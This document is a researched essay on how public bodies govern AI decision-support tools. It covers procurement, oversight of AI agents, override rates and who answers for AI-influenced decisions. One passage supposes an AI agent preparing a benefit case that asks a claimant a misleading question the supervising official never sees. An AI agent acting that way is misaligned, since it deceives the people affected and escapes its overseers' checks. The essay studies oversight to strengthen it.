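Many public bodies buy their AI, so suppliers make some of these choices. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which could not build AI tools themselves.

Who could approve or refuse a tool depended on the city and the price. One city's policy required an AI review, and when a supplier said that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, the official in charge refused to buy the tool. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it, and many tools that failed the city's standards went ahead. Some cities also let employees buy anything below a price limit with a government card. Cities set the limit because they have traditionally treated expensive projects as risky. It works badly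 for AI because a cheap subscription or a free chatbot can influence many decisions without any reviewer knowing.

Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use the system. Once a tool began to cause harm, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. Some contracts include an indemnity, which sets out whether the supplier will compensate the city if, for example, someone sues it for bias. An indemnity does not oblige the supplier to explain a decision to the person affected. One of the agencies in Kawakami and colleagues' study found that an AI tool for assessing road conditions was directing investment towards wealthy neighbourhoods. When the agency asked why, the supplier refused to explain, again saying the information was proprietary, but the agency still had to answer to its residents.

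A tougher contract might have helped, but participants feared that suppliers would refuse to sign it and would sell to less demanding customers instead. No supplier took part in either American study, so neither includes the companies' own reasons for secrecy. Disclosing some information could plausibly help competitors, but that is a weaker reason for withholding a model's error rates than for withholding its code.

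Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, list what a public body should put in a contract if it wants its staff to keep control. The contract should specify when an official must confirm a decision, how to override or suspend the system, what the system records, and who approves updates to the model. It should also require tests with representative users before the system goes live. In one of their examples, an official can override every recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. If the buyer omits these terms, the supplier decides them, and officials may become "passive verifiers". The argument is theoretical, and the researchers have not tested whether better contracts lead to better decisions.

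Whoever writes the contract's logging clause would also decide for caseworkers and clients whether AI advice goes on file. One of the Danish caseworkers had wanted to keep it off file.

Public bodies sometimes end up with AI that nobody there chose to introduce. Participants in both American studies said that suppliers had added AI features to software the city was already using. Several city employees then struggled to switch these features off.

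Managers set caseloads, whether or not a public body builds its own AI. In the Swedish municipality whose software suggests decisions, a caseworker said that each caseworker handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 elsewhere. Someone who works 160 hours a month could spend one hour on each of 160 households, or more than five on each of 30. The comparison is rough, because software and job coaches have taken over some of the work. Still, a caseworker who doubts a suggestion has to find time within their caseload to investigate it.

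The table lists these decisions and says whether the interviews identify anyone who must answer for them.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Agency leaders and developers (Kawakami and colleagues) | No named person; people sue the agency |
| Which data it uses | Policymakers, in the Danish benefit scheme (Roehl) | No named person; citizens have only the ordinary appeal |
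| How to balance false alarms against missed cases | Mostly developers, whose judgement managers trust (Dankloff and colleagues) | No named person; it is not always clear who has the final say on using a model |
| Whether to buy the tool | An employee, a department or a reviewer, depending on the city and price (Johnson and colleagues) | A reviewer, if approval is compulsory; possibly nobody for cheap tools |
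| What the supplier must disclose and pay for | City and supplier, in the contract (Johnson and colleagues) | The supplier, but only as far as the contract goes |
| How officials confirm, override and record decisions | The buyer, or the supplier if the contract omits it (Abbasi and colleagues) | Depends on the roles and records that the contract requires |
| How many cases each official handles | Municipal managers, in the Swedish interviews | No named person for errors due to lack of time |

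The blanks in the last column are weak evidence that nobody is answerable. Most of these researchers were studying something else, such as fairness or purchasing, and they kept their participants anonymous. A public body can also name someone, as DWP does with the senior responsible owner of its advances model. The Dutch finding is stronger evidence, because the researchers were studying who does what and still could not always establish who made the final decisions.

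### Approval when a system takes many steps

City employees disagreed about who should check a tool after the city buys it. In Johnson and colleagues' interviews, seven participants thought the supplier should monitor performance, while four said their cities did it themselves. One city had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detection system because the supplier provided neither results nor advice on how to produce them. Leaving monitoring to suppliers saves the city effort, but suppliers have little incentive to report bad results.

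Monitoring becomes harder with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as databases. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies about how their organisations oversee digital projects. Project teams seek approval at specific points, such as when they start a project, use a new kind of data or add a feature. Specialists in data protection or security then examine the plan and can veto it. After approval, the agencies generally do not treat oversight as a continuing task. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

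This procedure suits software that does the same thing every day. An agent that prepares a benefit case might look up income records, write to the claimant, interpret the reply and draft a decision. An official who sees only the draft can reject it, but may not learn that the agent asked the claimant a misleading question. If the agent stopped for approval at every step, the official would have more formal control, but might soon approve steps without reading them.

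Schmitz and colleagues conclude that specialist units cannot keep up with the number of events that agents produce, and that much of the oversight must move to the departments that use the agents. They would keep some central oversight and involve non-technical staff in designing the screens they use to supervise agents. This may be difficult, because their interviewees said that staff outside the digital units had limited digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. Moving oversight to these staff without giving them more time or training would make them answerable for agents they could not properly supervise.

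The study has two limitations. Its conclusions about agents are mostly inferred from interviews about existing digital projects. The inference is plausible, because a procedure that relies on a project team to report changes will miss whatever an agent does between reports. All six officials had also attended a course on AI coordinated by the lead researcher, and probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

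Interviewees described closer cooperation as a partial remedy. Project teams often saw the approval units as adversaries, and some cut back their plans before showing them to these units. Projects went more smoothly when the specialists joined the steering team from the start.

### Where managers and frontline staff disagree

Frontline staff use "support" for four arrangements, from help with paperwork to a recommendation that a person signs. Managers and developers more often use the word to say that AI will not replace people or that it will save time. A promise not to replace anyone is compatible with all four arrangements, so a caseworker who hears it still does not know whether the new system will sort emails or produce recommendations that are hard to refuse.

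A developer told Kawakami and colleagues that frontline workers kept worrying however often the team explained that the tool would inform their decisions and not replace them as decision-makers. Leaders and developers tended to blame this on fear of job losses, ideas from the media or a lack of technical knowledge. The frontline participants gave other reasons. They expected extra work entering consistent data, and one resented hearing that the tool only required people to push a button.

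They also worried about how the scores would be used outside the agency. One worker, who had tested a tool for deciding when children in care could go home, imagined a lawyer telling a court that, according to the agency's own tool, a family would probably be fine, when staff knew of violence or drug use in the home. The worker could then override the score inside the agency but still have to defend the override in court.

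The managers' explanation has some support. Participants in the British interviews also reported that council staff feared for their jobs, and some of the social service specialists interviewed in Estonia and Denmark worried about lower demand for their profession. The American study included only four frontline workers, and their agency had put them in touch with the researchers. Even so, a manager who treats every objection as a fear of replacement will repeat the same promise and leave the workload and the court case unaddressed.

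The two groups also disagree about consultation. Agency leaders and developers said they involved frontline staff, mainly by having them try out tools late in development. A frontline worker said that colleagues in one pilot were taking part without making a real effort. They may have lacked the time to examine the tool, been unsure what feedback the developers wanted, or been afraid of insulting them. A pilot without complaints therefore does not necessarily mean that staff accept a tool. Researchers who watch officials at work, as one ethnographer did at a Dutch regulator, can judge this better.

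In Sweden, the disagreement was about how time was saved and used. Caseworkers in the municipality that had promised more client contact welcomed the lighter paperwork, but one said the software itself had made no difference. The time saved came mainly from a decision to stop routinely asking clients for all their documents, which needed no AI. Caseworkers then felt obliged to meet every client once a month. One of them felt controlled and wanted to judge which clients needed a meeting. The saved time went towards this monthly target, which left the caseworker less discretion over how to use it.

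Caseworkers in the more automated municipality had fewer complaints. One liked deciding in peace, without having to refuse an application face to face. But some colleagues who wanted to work more closely with clients had already left, and the researchers interviewed only people who had stayed.

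## What the support framing implies for authority and responsibility

Managers and frontline staff disagree about what support means, but both usually conclude from the framing that the person is responsible, because the AI only advises and the person decides. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used this argument to defend a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red for risk. Gualdi and Cordella's *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2021) reports that when campaigners said the tool discriminated, the department answered that the tool only sorted applications and that officials made the final decisions.

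Whether a rating is only advice depends on how the office treats it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules. The visa office in Croydon, south London, had such a rule. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, the report of a 2017 inspection by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), found that managers did not have to review decisions that matched the rating, except in general quality checks. An official who followed the rating was therefore less likely to face questions than one who departed from it.

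In Croydon, an official issued or refused every visa, so the claim that a person decides was true on paper. But the claim also depends on whether the conditions in which officials work let them use the decision authority they are recognised as having.

Even an official who decides freely may not be the only person responsible. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, a person's contribution to the outcome. An official's signature establishes role responsibility but is weak evidence of causal responsibility. An official may also be responsible for one refusal without being responsible for a pattern across thousands of refusals. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the visa streaming tool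 itself as discriminatory and irrational, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). No visa officer could have answered that charge, because none chose how the tool rated applicants.

### What makes the final say real

An official's final say is real to the extent that the official knows how reliable the AI's recommendation is, has other evidence, has time to weigh that evidence, is allowed to depart from the recommendation, and is not penalised for doing so.

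To judge how reliable a recommendation is, people need to know when it is likely to be wrong. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) quotes an American radiologist who wanted software to warn when image quality was poor or a scan was unlike its training data. Such warnings would probably help more than an explanation of the model's mathematics. Caseworkers at the Swedish employment service had no comparable information.

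Officials need evidence beyond the recommendation because an official who gets every fact through the system has no independent way to check it. According to the inspection report, visa officials had the application and its supporting documents, and for amber and red cases they could verify documents, telephone claimed employers or interview British sponsors. This does not support Gualdi and Cordella's view that the officials could see only data that had lost its context and so were largely unable to check the system independently. The tool did influence which applications received these extra checks, so a false statement in a green application was more likely to go unnoticed.

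Lack of time can remove the final say even when the official has the evidence. Suppose an official works a seven-hour day with no breaks or meetings, and needs five minutes to read a case and confirm the recommendation but 30 minutes to investigate a doubt and justify a different decision. With 40 cases, the official can investigate eight. With 80, the official can't investigate even one, because confirming the other 79 takes 395 minutes and leaves only 25. The average time per case falls only by half, from 10.5 minutes to 5.25, so it understates the loss of the ability to disagree.

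Croydon expected each official to make 75 decisions a day on green visitor applications, 35 on amber or 25 on red. Over a seven-hour day, that allows 5.6, 12 and about 17 minutes per decision. Managers said they had set these benchmarks with staff and that they were demanding but achievable. Spending less time on green cases may be sensible, since those applicants were more likely to have a record of complying with visa rules. But staff repeatedly told inspectors that the office put quantity before quality. The inspectors warned that demanding targets could worsen officials' tendency to look for evidence that fits the rating (confirmation bias), but did not measure how often this affected decisions.

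Permission to depart from a system's recommendation has to cover reasons the system did not consider. Two of the American bank employees in Lee and colleagues' study described customers whose bankruptcies followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The employees thought the lending system had misjudged these customers, but it gave them little ability to record the circumstances or change the result. Swedish caseworkers were permitted to override their system, but needed other people's agreement to do so.

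Penalties for departing from a recommendation can be informal. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that, once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A duty to give reasons becomes a penalty when it applies only to disagreement, because a tired or unsure official can then avoid extra work by agreeing. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* later recommended a review system for the visa tool that covered all three ratings, which could have exposed careless agreement as well as careless disagreement.

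The conditions can also conflict. Lopez and Rehak argue in *Re-shaping the work of decision-making* that case officers must handle more cases because they have AI, while also exercising the real agency that European law demands, understanding how the AI reached its proposal, and following rules on justifying their agreement or disagreement. They think this often leaves officers in an almost impossible position. An employer could ease the conflict by lowering caseloads, but would then give up some of the savings that justified the tool.

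Officials have always worked in a hurry, relied on other people's reports and worried about what their managers would think, so it would be unfair to demand perfect conditions only when AI is involved. But when rushed officials without AI fall back on habit or first impressions, even a poor decision is still their own. If they fall back on an AI recommendation instead, the people who built and configured the system have more influence over the outcome than the official who signs.

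### How much the official contributes

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to measure how much of a decision comes from the person. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a decision with probability p of approval, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). If an office approves half of its cases, the entropy is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision. If it approves 99%, the next decision is much easier to guess, and the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

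When a system gives a single recommendation, the person's share of causal responsibility is:

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the recommendation and Z is the decision. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. The ratio is 1 if the recommendation gives no information about the decision, and 0 if it determines the decision. The general formula also accounts for everything else the automated system measured or inferred.

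Suppose a system recommends approval in half the cases and refusal in the rest, and an official follows both recommendations equally often. Half of the final decisions are then approvals, so H(Z) is one bit and the score equals the remaining uncertainty.

| What the official does | Share of recommendations followed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1.00 |
| Follows slightly more often than not | 55% | 0.99 |
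| Follows nearly always | 95% | 0.29 |
| Follows almost without exception | 99% | 0.08 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0.00 |

The measure captures influence rather than good judgement, so the coin flipper gets the highest possible score without reading any files. Random disagreement scores well because it makes the decision hard to predict from the recommendation, and the formula attributes all of that unpredictability to the person. For the same reason, an official who rejects one recommendation in 20 at random scores 0.29, the same as a colleague who finds the one in 20 that is wrong.

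Neither a low score nor a high agreement rate proves that an official was careless. To tell a careful official from one who approves everything unread, an auditor would need other evidence, such as the time spent on each file or the official's response to planted errors.

In January and February 2017 the Croydon office approved 96% of green visitor applications, 81% of amber ones and 49% of red ones. Applying the formula to these rates and the number of applications in each group gives a score of about 0.73, which means that knowing the rating removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty about the outcome. This offers some support for the Home Office's claim that officials did more than confirm ratings. But 0.73 is an upper limit, because the full formula would also include the answers that produced each rating, which could only lower the score. The score also does not measure how carefully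 officials read the green applications.

Douer and Meyer's most important result is that, in their model, the operator's causal responsibility shrinks as the machine improves. They modelled a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who always has the final word. The operator is rational, knows how good the system is and has separate information about each object. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share of causal responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The operator defers because deferring is usually right, since the model includes no pressure or bias.

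The same reasoning would apply to a benefits office, where a careful official might satisfy all five conditions and still contribute little because the AI was better at the task. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a person in such a system may satisfy the regulations but have little effect on results, while exposing that person to unjustified blame.

This argument goes too far if it treats little influence as little authority. An official who can stop a wrong decision has authority even if the need seldom arises, and may deserve blame for failing to use it. The measure is also an average over many cases, so it is weak evidence about a single disputed decision, such as a refusal that an official imposed against the AI's advice.

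In the model, the operator's share rises again when the operator and the system's designers differ greatly in how they weigh the two kinds of mistake, because the operator then has reason to disagree with the system more often. With a system three times as good as the operator, a very large difference raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. Similarly, a caseworker who thinks wrongly refusing a benefit is far worse than wrongly paying it could have good reason to depart from an accurate system whose designers thought the opposite. A more accurate system would not settle that dispute, because it would be about values.

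### Answering for what the AI decided

The term accountability-authority asymmetry comes from Lee and colleagues' interviews with 16 American workers: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people grouped as management, who included crew members at a chain as well as managers. Participants were interviewed at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each, and they demonstrated the software they used. The researchers asked who made the important decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it, and who suffered when it went wrong. They found that AI had three roles.

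When the AI acted as an assistant, it suggested diagnoses or flagged abnormalities on scans, and doctors kept both the authority to decide and accountability for the decision. Doctors complained mainly about help that did not match their level of experience. Experts wanted brief signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed longer explanations.

The asymmetry was clearest when the AI acted as an arbiter, approving or refusing loans while bank employees explained the results to customers. One banker said customers did not ask the system why it had refused them: "they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could only apologise to the other. Bank employees wanted to know which facts had led to a refusal and what the customer could change, so they could give useful advice.

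When the AI acted as a manager, it set the expected course of action, for example by assigning staff to workstations or recommending a job candidate. Workers could sometimes depart from it, but had to justify doing so. At one workplace, somebody came once a week to check that staff were following the system. A supply chain analyst defended compliance, saying that ignoring the system's output "breaks everything for everyone else". This is a fair point about shared schedules, but it applies less well to benefit claims. A caseworker who departs from a recommendation for one claimant does not usually disrupt anyone else's case, although equal treatment may suffer.

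None of these workers was interviewed about a government office, so the study cannot show how common the asymmetry is there. Each role also came mainly from one type of work, so the doctors may have kept their authority because their AI only advised, or because medicine is a profession powerful enough to keep it anyway. The interviews took place no later than 2024, when the researchers published other results from the same sessions, so the study reveals little about the AI agents that offices use now.

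The bank employees' accountability was also narrower than that of public officials. They had to face disappointed customers, but the published interviews do not describe anyone being formally sanctioned for the system's decision. A public official may have to justify a refusal to an appeal body or a court.

Even so, the roles fit some public offices well. Swedish employment caseworkers, who had to pass on explanations written by software, were in much the same position as the bank employees. The visa officers in Croydon had elements of two roles. They could refuse a green application or approve a red one, as doctors can reject a suggested diagnosis, but the review rule and daily targets made it easier to agree with the rating, as in the manager role. The same job title or AI system can therefore involve different amounts of authority from one case to the next.

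### Blame, many hands and the responsibility gap

The asymmetry can exist even when every decision is correct, whereas a moral crumple zone appears after a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She coined the term for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

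Elish links this directly to the support framing. The University of Miami School of Law's earlier summary of her argument, *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, describes a common claim that robots will work alongside people rather than replace them, and that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. She argues that in practice, shared control complicates accountability. The claim could make matters worse after an accident, because anyone who believed it would ask why the human did not step in.

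Her evidence comes from a few prominent accidents, so it shows that crumple zones can form but not how often. The visa tool is a partial counterexample. The legal challenge was against the Home Office, government lawyers replied on behalf of the Home Secretary, and in August 2020 the department agreed to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. No visa officer had to defend the tool in court. An official could still become a crumple zone inside the organisation, through a poor appraisal or a disciplinary case. Experiments on public blame test whether citizens also hold officials responsible.

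In other cases, responsibility is spread so widely that it is hard to hold anyone to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Large organisations make decisions through so many people that each can truthfully say they contributed only a little. AI adds more people, including data scientists, suppliers and the officials whose past decisions trained the model. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about workplaces, where the person who uses an AI system may not be the one who chose how much autonomy it has or who benefits from it.

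The problem of many hands and moral crumple zones can occur together. If nobody knows which manager or supplier caused an error, the person whose name is on the decision is the easiest to find. Keeping records of who chose the data, the threshold and the caseload would help, but would not settle how much blame each person deserves.

Unlike the problem of many hands, which involves too many candidates for responsibility, a responsibility gap leaves no suitable candidate. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, in principle, predict what their machines will do, so it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or legally liable. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

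*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (2024) divides philosophers into optimists, who think technical measures, human-centred measures or a mixture of both can fill responsibility gaps, and pessimists, who doubt that anything can. Champagne and Tonkens hold that a person can agree in advance to take the blame for what a machine does. A senior official who signs off a model could make such a commitment, but a caseworker who must accept the blame to keep a job has not meaningfully volunteered.

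Other philosophers deny that there is a serious problem. Tigard argues that there is no gap. The philosopher Gogoshin notes that Himmelreich, Robillard and Königs argue or assume that gaps exist but do no harm. The claim that gaps are harmless is easier to accept for blame than for accountability. A claimant who loses a benefit through an unforeseeable error may not need anyone to blame, but does need an explanation, a correction and the missing money, all of which an office can provide without finding anyone at fault.

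Matthias's argument also applies to fewer public systems than it may seem to. The visa tool sorted applications through a series of yes-or-no questions, and staff in Croydon could trace a jump in amber ratings to the temporary deletion of one question. The details of the tool were knowable, but the public knew little about them because the Home Office kept them secret. A model that learns from data can be harder to explain, but its errors are still foreseeable in aggregate. The Swedish agency could not have known which jobseekers its system would misjudge, but it had accuracy figures, so it could expect many errors and plan for appeals and corrections.

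### Who should answer

The simplest view is that officials who have the final say make the decision and are responsible for it. The Home Office took this position on visas, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar one when the defendant Eric Loomis objected to the use of a risk score in his sentencing. Gualdi and Cordella report that the court accepted the sentence partly because the score was only one of the factors the judge had considered. Under this view, the affected person has a specific official to question, and the official has a reason to check the AI, since checking might seem pointless if the official could always blame the system.

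The support framing is weak because it assumes that the human decision-maker has a real final say. A judge with a full case file, time to read it and security of office may well have one, but a caseworker with five minutes and a target to meet may not. Both would satisfy a rule that only requires a human decision. Even where the final say is real, the person who signs can answer for the individual decision but not for the design of the system.

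A second group of scholars would place most of the responsibility on the organisation. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, start from a traditional bargain in public service. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in return for carrying little blame for decisions that follow the organisation's rules. This bargain suggests that an office that tells its caseworkers to follow an AI system should answer for the system's mistakes.

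Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and machines. They argue that institutions and developers create ethics sinks through their design decisions, and that AI does not make them inevitable. They want public bodies to keep clear lines of human accountability up to elected politicians, and to make sure staff can verify that an AI system works correctly. They would introduce AI only where it does not weaken a public body's legitimacy or its ability to serve the public over the long term.

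The visa case supports them in one respect, because only the department could replace the tool. It later adopted a different way of routing applications, and ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* found that this appeared to comply with equality law. But holding an organisation responsible can also let the people in it avoid accountability. If a department pays compensation out of public money and nobody's career suffers, it may have little reason to improve. Schmitz and Bryson insist on human lines of accountability to prevent this, though a named senior official can also become a scapegoat for a system that others designed. The bargain also should not excuse a caseworker who notices an obvious mistake, has the power to correct it and signs anyway.

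In *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making* (2024), Gualdi and Cordella argue that it is a mistake to look for a single responsible party, because AI becomes so entwined with legal and administrative rules that nobody can cleanly separate its contribution from the official's. They call the result "entangled accountability", in which responsibility is spread across human and machine contributions. They want public bodies to open the whole process to scrutiny, including the algorithm, instead of examining the official and the software separately.

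This makes sense as a method of investigation, since an inquiry into a refused visa should look at the rating, the targets and the review rules as well as the officer's reasons. It is much less convincing as an account of who must answer for the decision. Schmitz and Bryson point out that accountability depends on responsiveness to penalties, and an AI system has no stake comparable to a person's concern about promotion or prison. A machine can contribute to a wrong decision, but assigning it a share of the responsibility may just reduce the share that people have to accept. Gualdi and Cordella rely on official documents and news reports about the visa tool and the Loomis case, which are good evidence of how institutions defended themselves but poor evidence of how individual officials thought.

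Goldsmith and Yang (2026) focus more on discretion than on blame in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. They argue that AI redistributes discretion between levels of an organisation, between professions, and between officials and citizens, rather than simply reducing or increasing it. Software may take over routine choices, while better information may give officials more room for judgement in difficult cases. Managers may see their staff's work more clearly, and citizens may find it easier to get information. The argument is mainly conceptual and uses cases as illustrations, so it shows what could happen rather than what usually does.

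If Goldsmith and Yang are right, accountability should move along with discretion. A city that lets its data team set the threshold for inspections should expect that team, rather than the inspectors, to explain and defend it. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that responsibility may instead become fragmented. They propose "accountable discretion", which includes keeping people in charge of decisions and involving citizens in oversight.

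When discretion moves from caseworkers to system designers, it also changes in kind. A caseworker can make an exception for a mother whose documents burned in a fire. A designer never meets her and so cannot do this, though the designer may treat thousands of people more fairly on average by adjusting a threshold. If caseworkers lose the power to make such exceptions, greater discretion elsewhere in the organisation does not help her.

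## What staff do with systems in use

Interviews record what officials say about their power to override a system. To learn how they use that power, researchers have counted overrides, compared decisions with later outcomes, recorded meetings and spent months inside agencies. The simplest of these methods is counting overrides, which Polish job centres did.

### Overrides in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", which determined the help they could apply for. About one in three fell into the third profile, which was for people with the lowest "employment potential" and excluded them from most regular programmes. The software calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor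 could then accept the profile or change it.

Counsellors rarely changed the profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors altered 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts early overrides at just under one in 100. It explains that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

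The ministry's statistics support the first explanation. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. That December, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. An override took longer because the counsellor had to type a justification. Counsellors also saw a reminder that the system registered every change.

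The ministry seems to have intended overrides to guard against dishonest claimants more than against faulty software, which is unusual. Its training material told counsellors they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. Claimants had little chance of prompting a correction, because some did not know that a counsellor had profiled them and nobody could appeal against a profile.

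The count also leaves out much of the counsellors' judgement. They decided how to phrase the questions, which to skip and how to record answers that did not fit. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Counsellors also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. When a counsellor steers the result by choosing an answer, the software records the counsellor as agreeing with it. The 0.58% therefore understates counsellors' influence, much of which no claimant or supervisor could see.

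*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology affected how well Polish staff could oversee the software. It criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on people's mental limitations, such as over-reliance on machines. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, since a counsellor may spot a mistake but not have time to correct it.

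Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in a government evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019, and it no longer exists.

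### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Staff override 30 recommendations, 20 of them wrong and 10 correct. The override rate is 3%. Staff have corrected a fifth of the system's errors but added 10 of their own, so total errors fall only from 100 to 90.

Other offices could have the same override rate and quite different results:

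| Office | Wrong recommendations | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Staff override only when the system is wrong | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Staff override at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 124 |
| Better system, and staff find every error | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knows only that staff override 3% of recommendations cannot tell whether they improve decisions or make them worse.

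The override rate sets an upper limit on how many of the software's mistakes staff can have corrected. Polish counsellors changed about six profiles in every 1,000, so they corrected at most about six mistakes per 1,000. If the software misjudged 5% of people, overrides caught no more than about 12% of its errors. But the published figures do not include an error rate, and it is hard to say what one would measure, because a profile was partly a judgement about who should get help, which no later event can prove right or wrong.

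Even when a system makes a testable prediction, the decision can make it hard to tell whether the prediction was right. If a jobseeker attends a training course and finds work, nobody observes whether they would have found work without it.

### Do departures improve decisions?

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service in 2022. An algorithm predicted whether each jobseeker would find work unaided within six months, and recommended either independent job search or a support programme. Caseworkers needed other people's agreement to override some of these recommendations. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, so the assignment was largely random. If one caseworker's jobseekers did better than another's, the difference was therefore probably due to the caseworker's decisions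 rather than to having easier clients.

Rambjer looked at the jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone. If a fixed number of programme places goes to those who need them most, the people left out should be the ones most likely to find work by themselves. Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered this group's employment rate by an estimated 1.3 percentage points compared with following it strictly, and also reduced employment among jobseekers as a whole. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, and some of these may have been lucky, since caseworkers made an average of about 147 decisions each.

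The algorithm that caseworkers were compared with was 68% accurate, not far above the 57% that random classification would have achieved. The agency updated it in April 2023 because it performed poorly, so a comparison today may give a different result.

Caseworkers sometimes rejected a programme recommendation because they expected the person to find work soon, and the people they picked out did better than a random selection would have. Poor judgement of people's prospects therefore does not fully explain the result, and Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well as need. For example, they gave more programme places to people born in Sweden, which offset the algorithm's tendency to recommend programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects justified. A caseworker could defend this as fairer, but employment fell among the Swedish-born as a result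 and did not change among immigrants.

Overrides are also hard to count in the Swedish data. The agency had no single field for the final decision, so Rambjer had to infer many decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months. Caseworkers recorded a reason only when they departed from a recommendation for job search assistance, one of three possible recommendations. They could also correct the input data and run the algorithm again, and if the new recommendation matched what they wanted, they no longer needed to override it.

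Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to human judgement. Call screeners there take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, see a risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the effect of a technical fault that made the tool show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) summarises the same study as showing that workers sought supervisors' approval when they thought the tool was mistaken.

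In Allegheny, a score counted as wrong if the tool had miscalculated it, regardless of whether the family turned out to be safe or dangerous. A screener who has just heard the caller's account may notice such an error fairly easily. The Swedish caseworkers had a harder task, since they had to improve on a correctly calculated but mediocre prediction, often after a single remote meeting. Staff may therefore be better at catching a model's faults than at outperforming a model that works correctly. This would explain why both results can be true, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

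Allegheny's screeners still rejected bad scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, whereas having to type a justification seems to have discouraged Polish counsellors from overriding the system. This may be because a supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it, while a Polish counsellor who typed a justification had to defend it alone later. Workload may matter just as much, because a screener also needs time to find the supervisor.

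*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises two further studies of the Allegheny tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners received very little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and played a group "game" to learn more about it. One condition for a real final say is knowing how reliable the tool is, but if both findings are right, knowing the case can partly make up for not knowing this.

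### Scores that staff set aside

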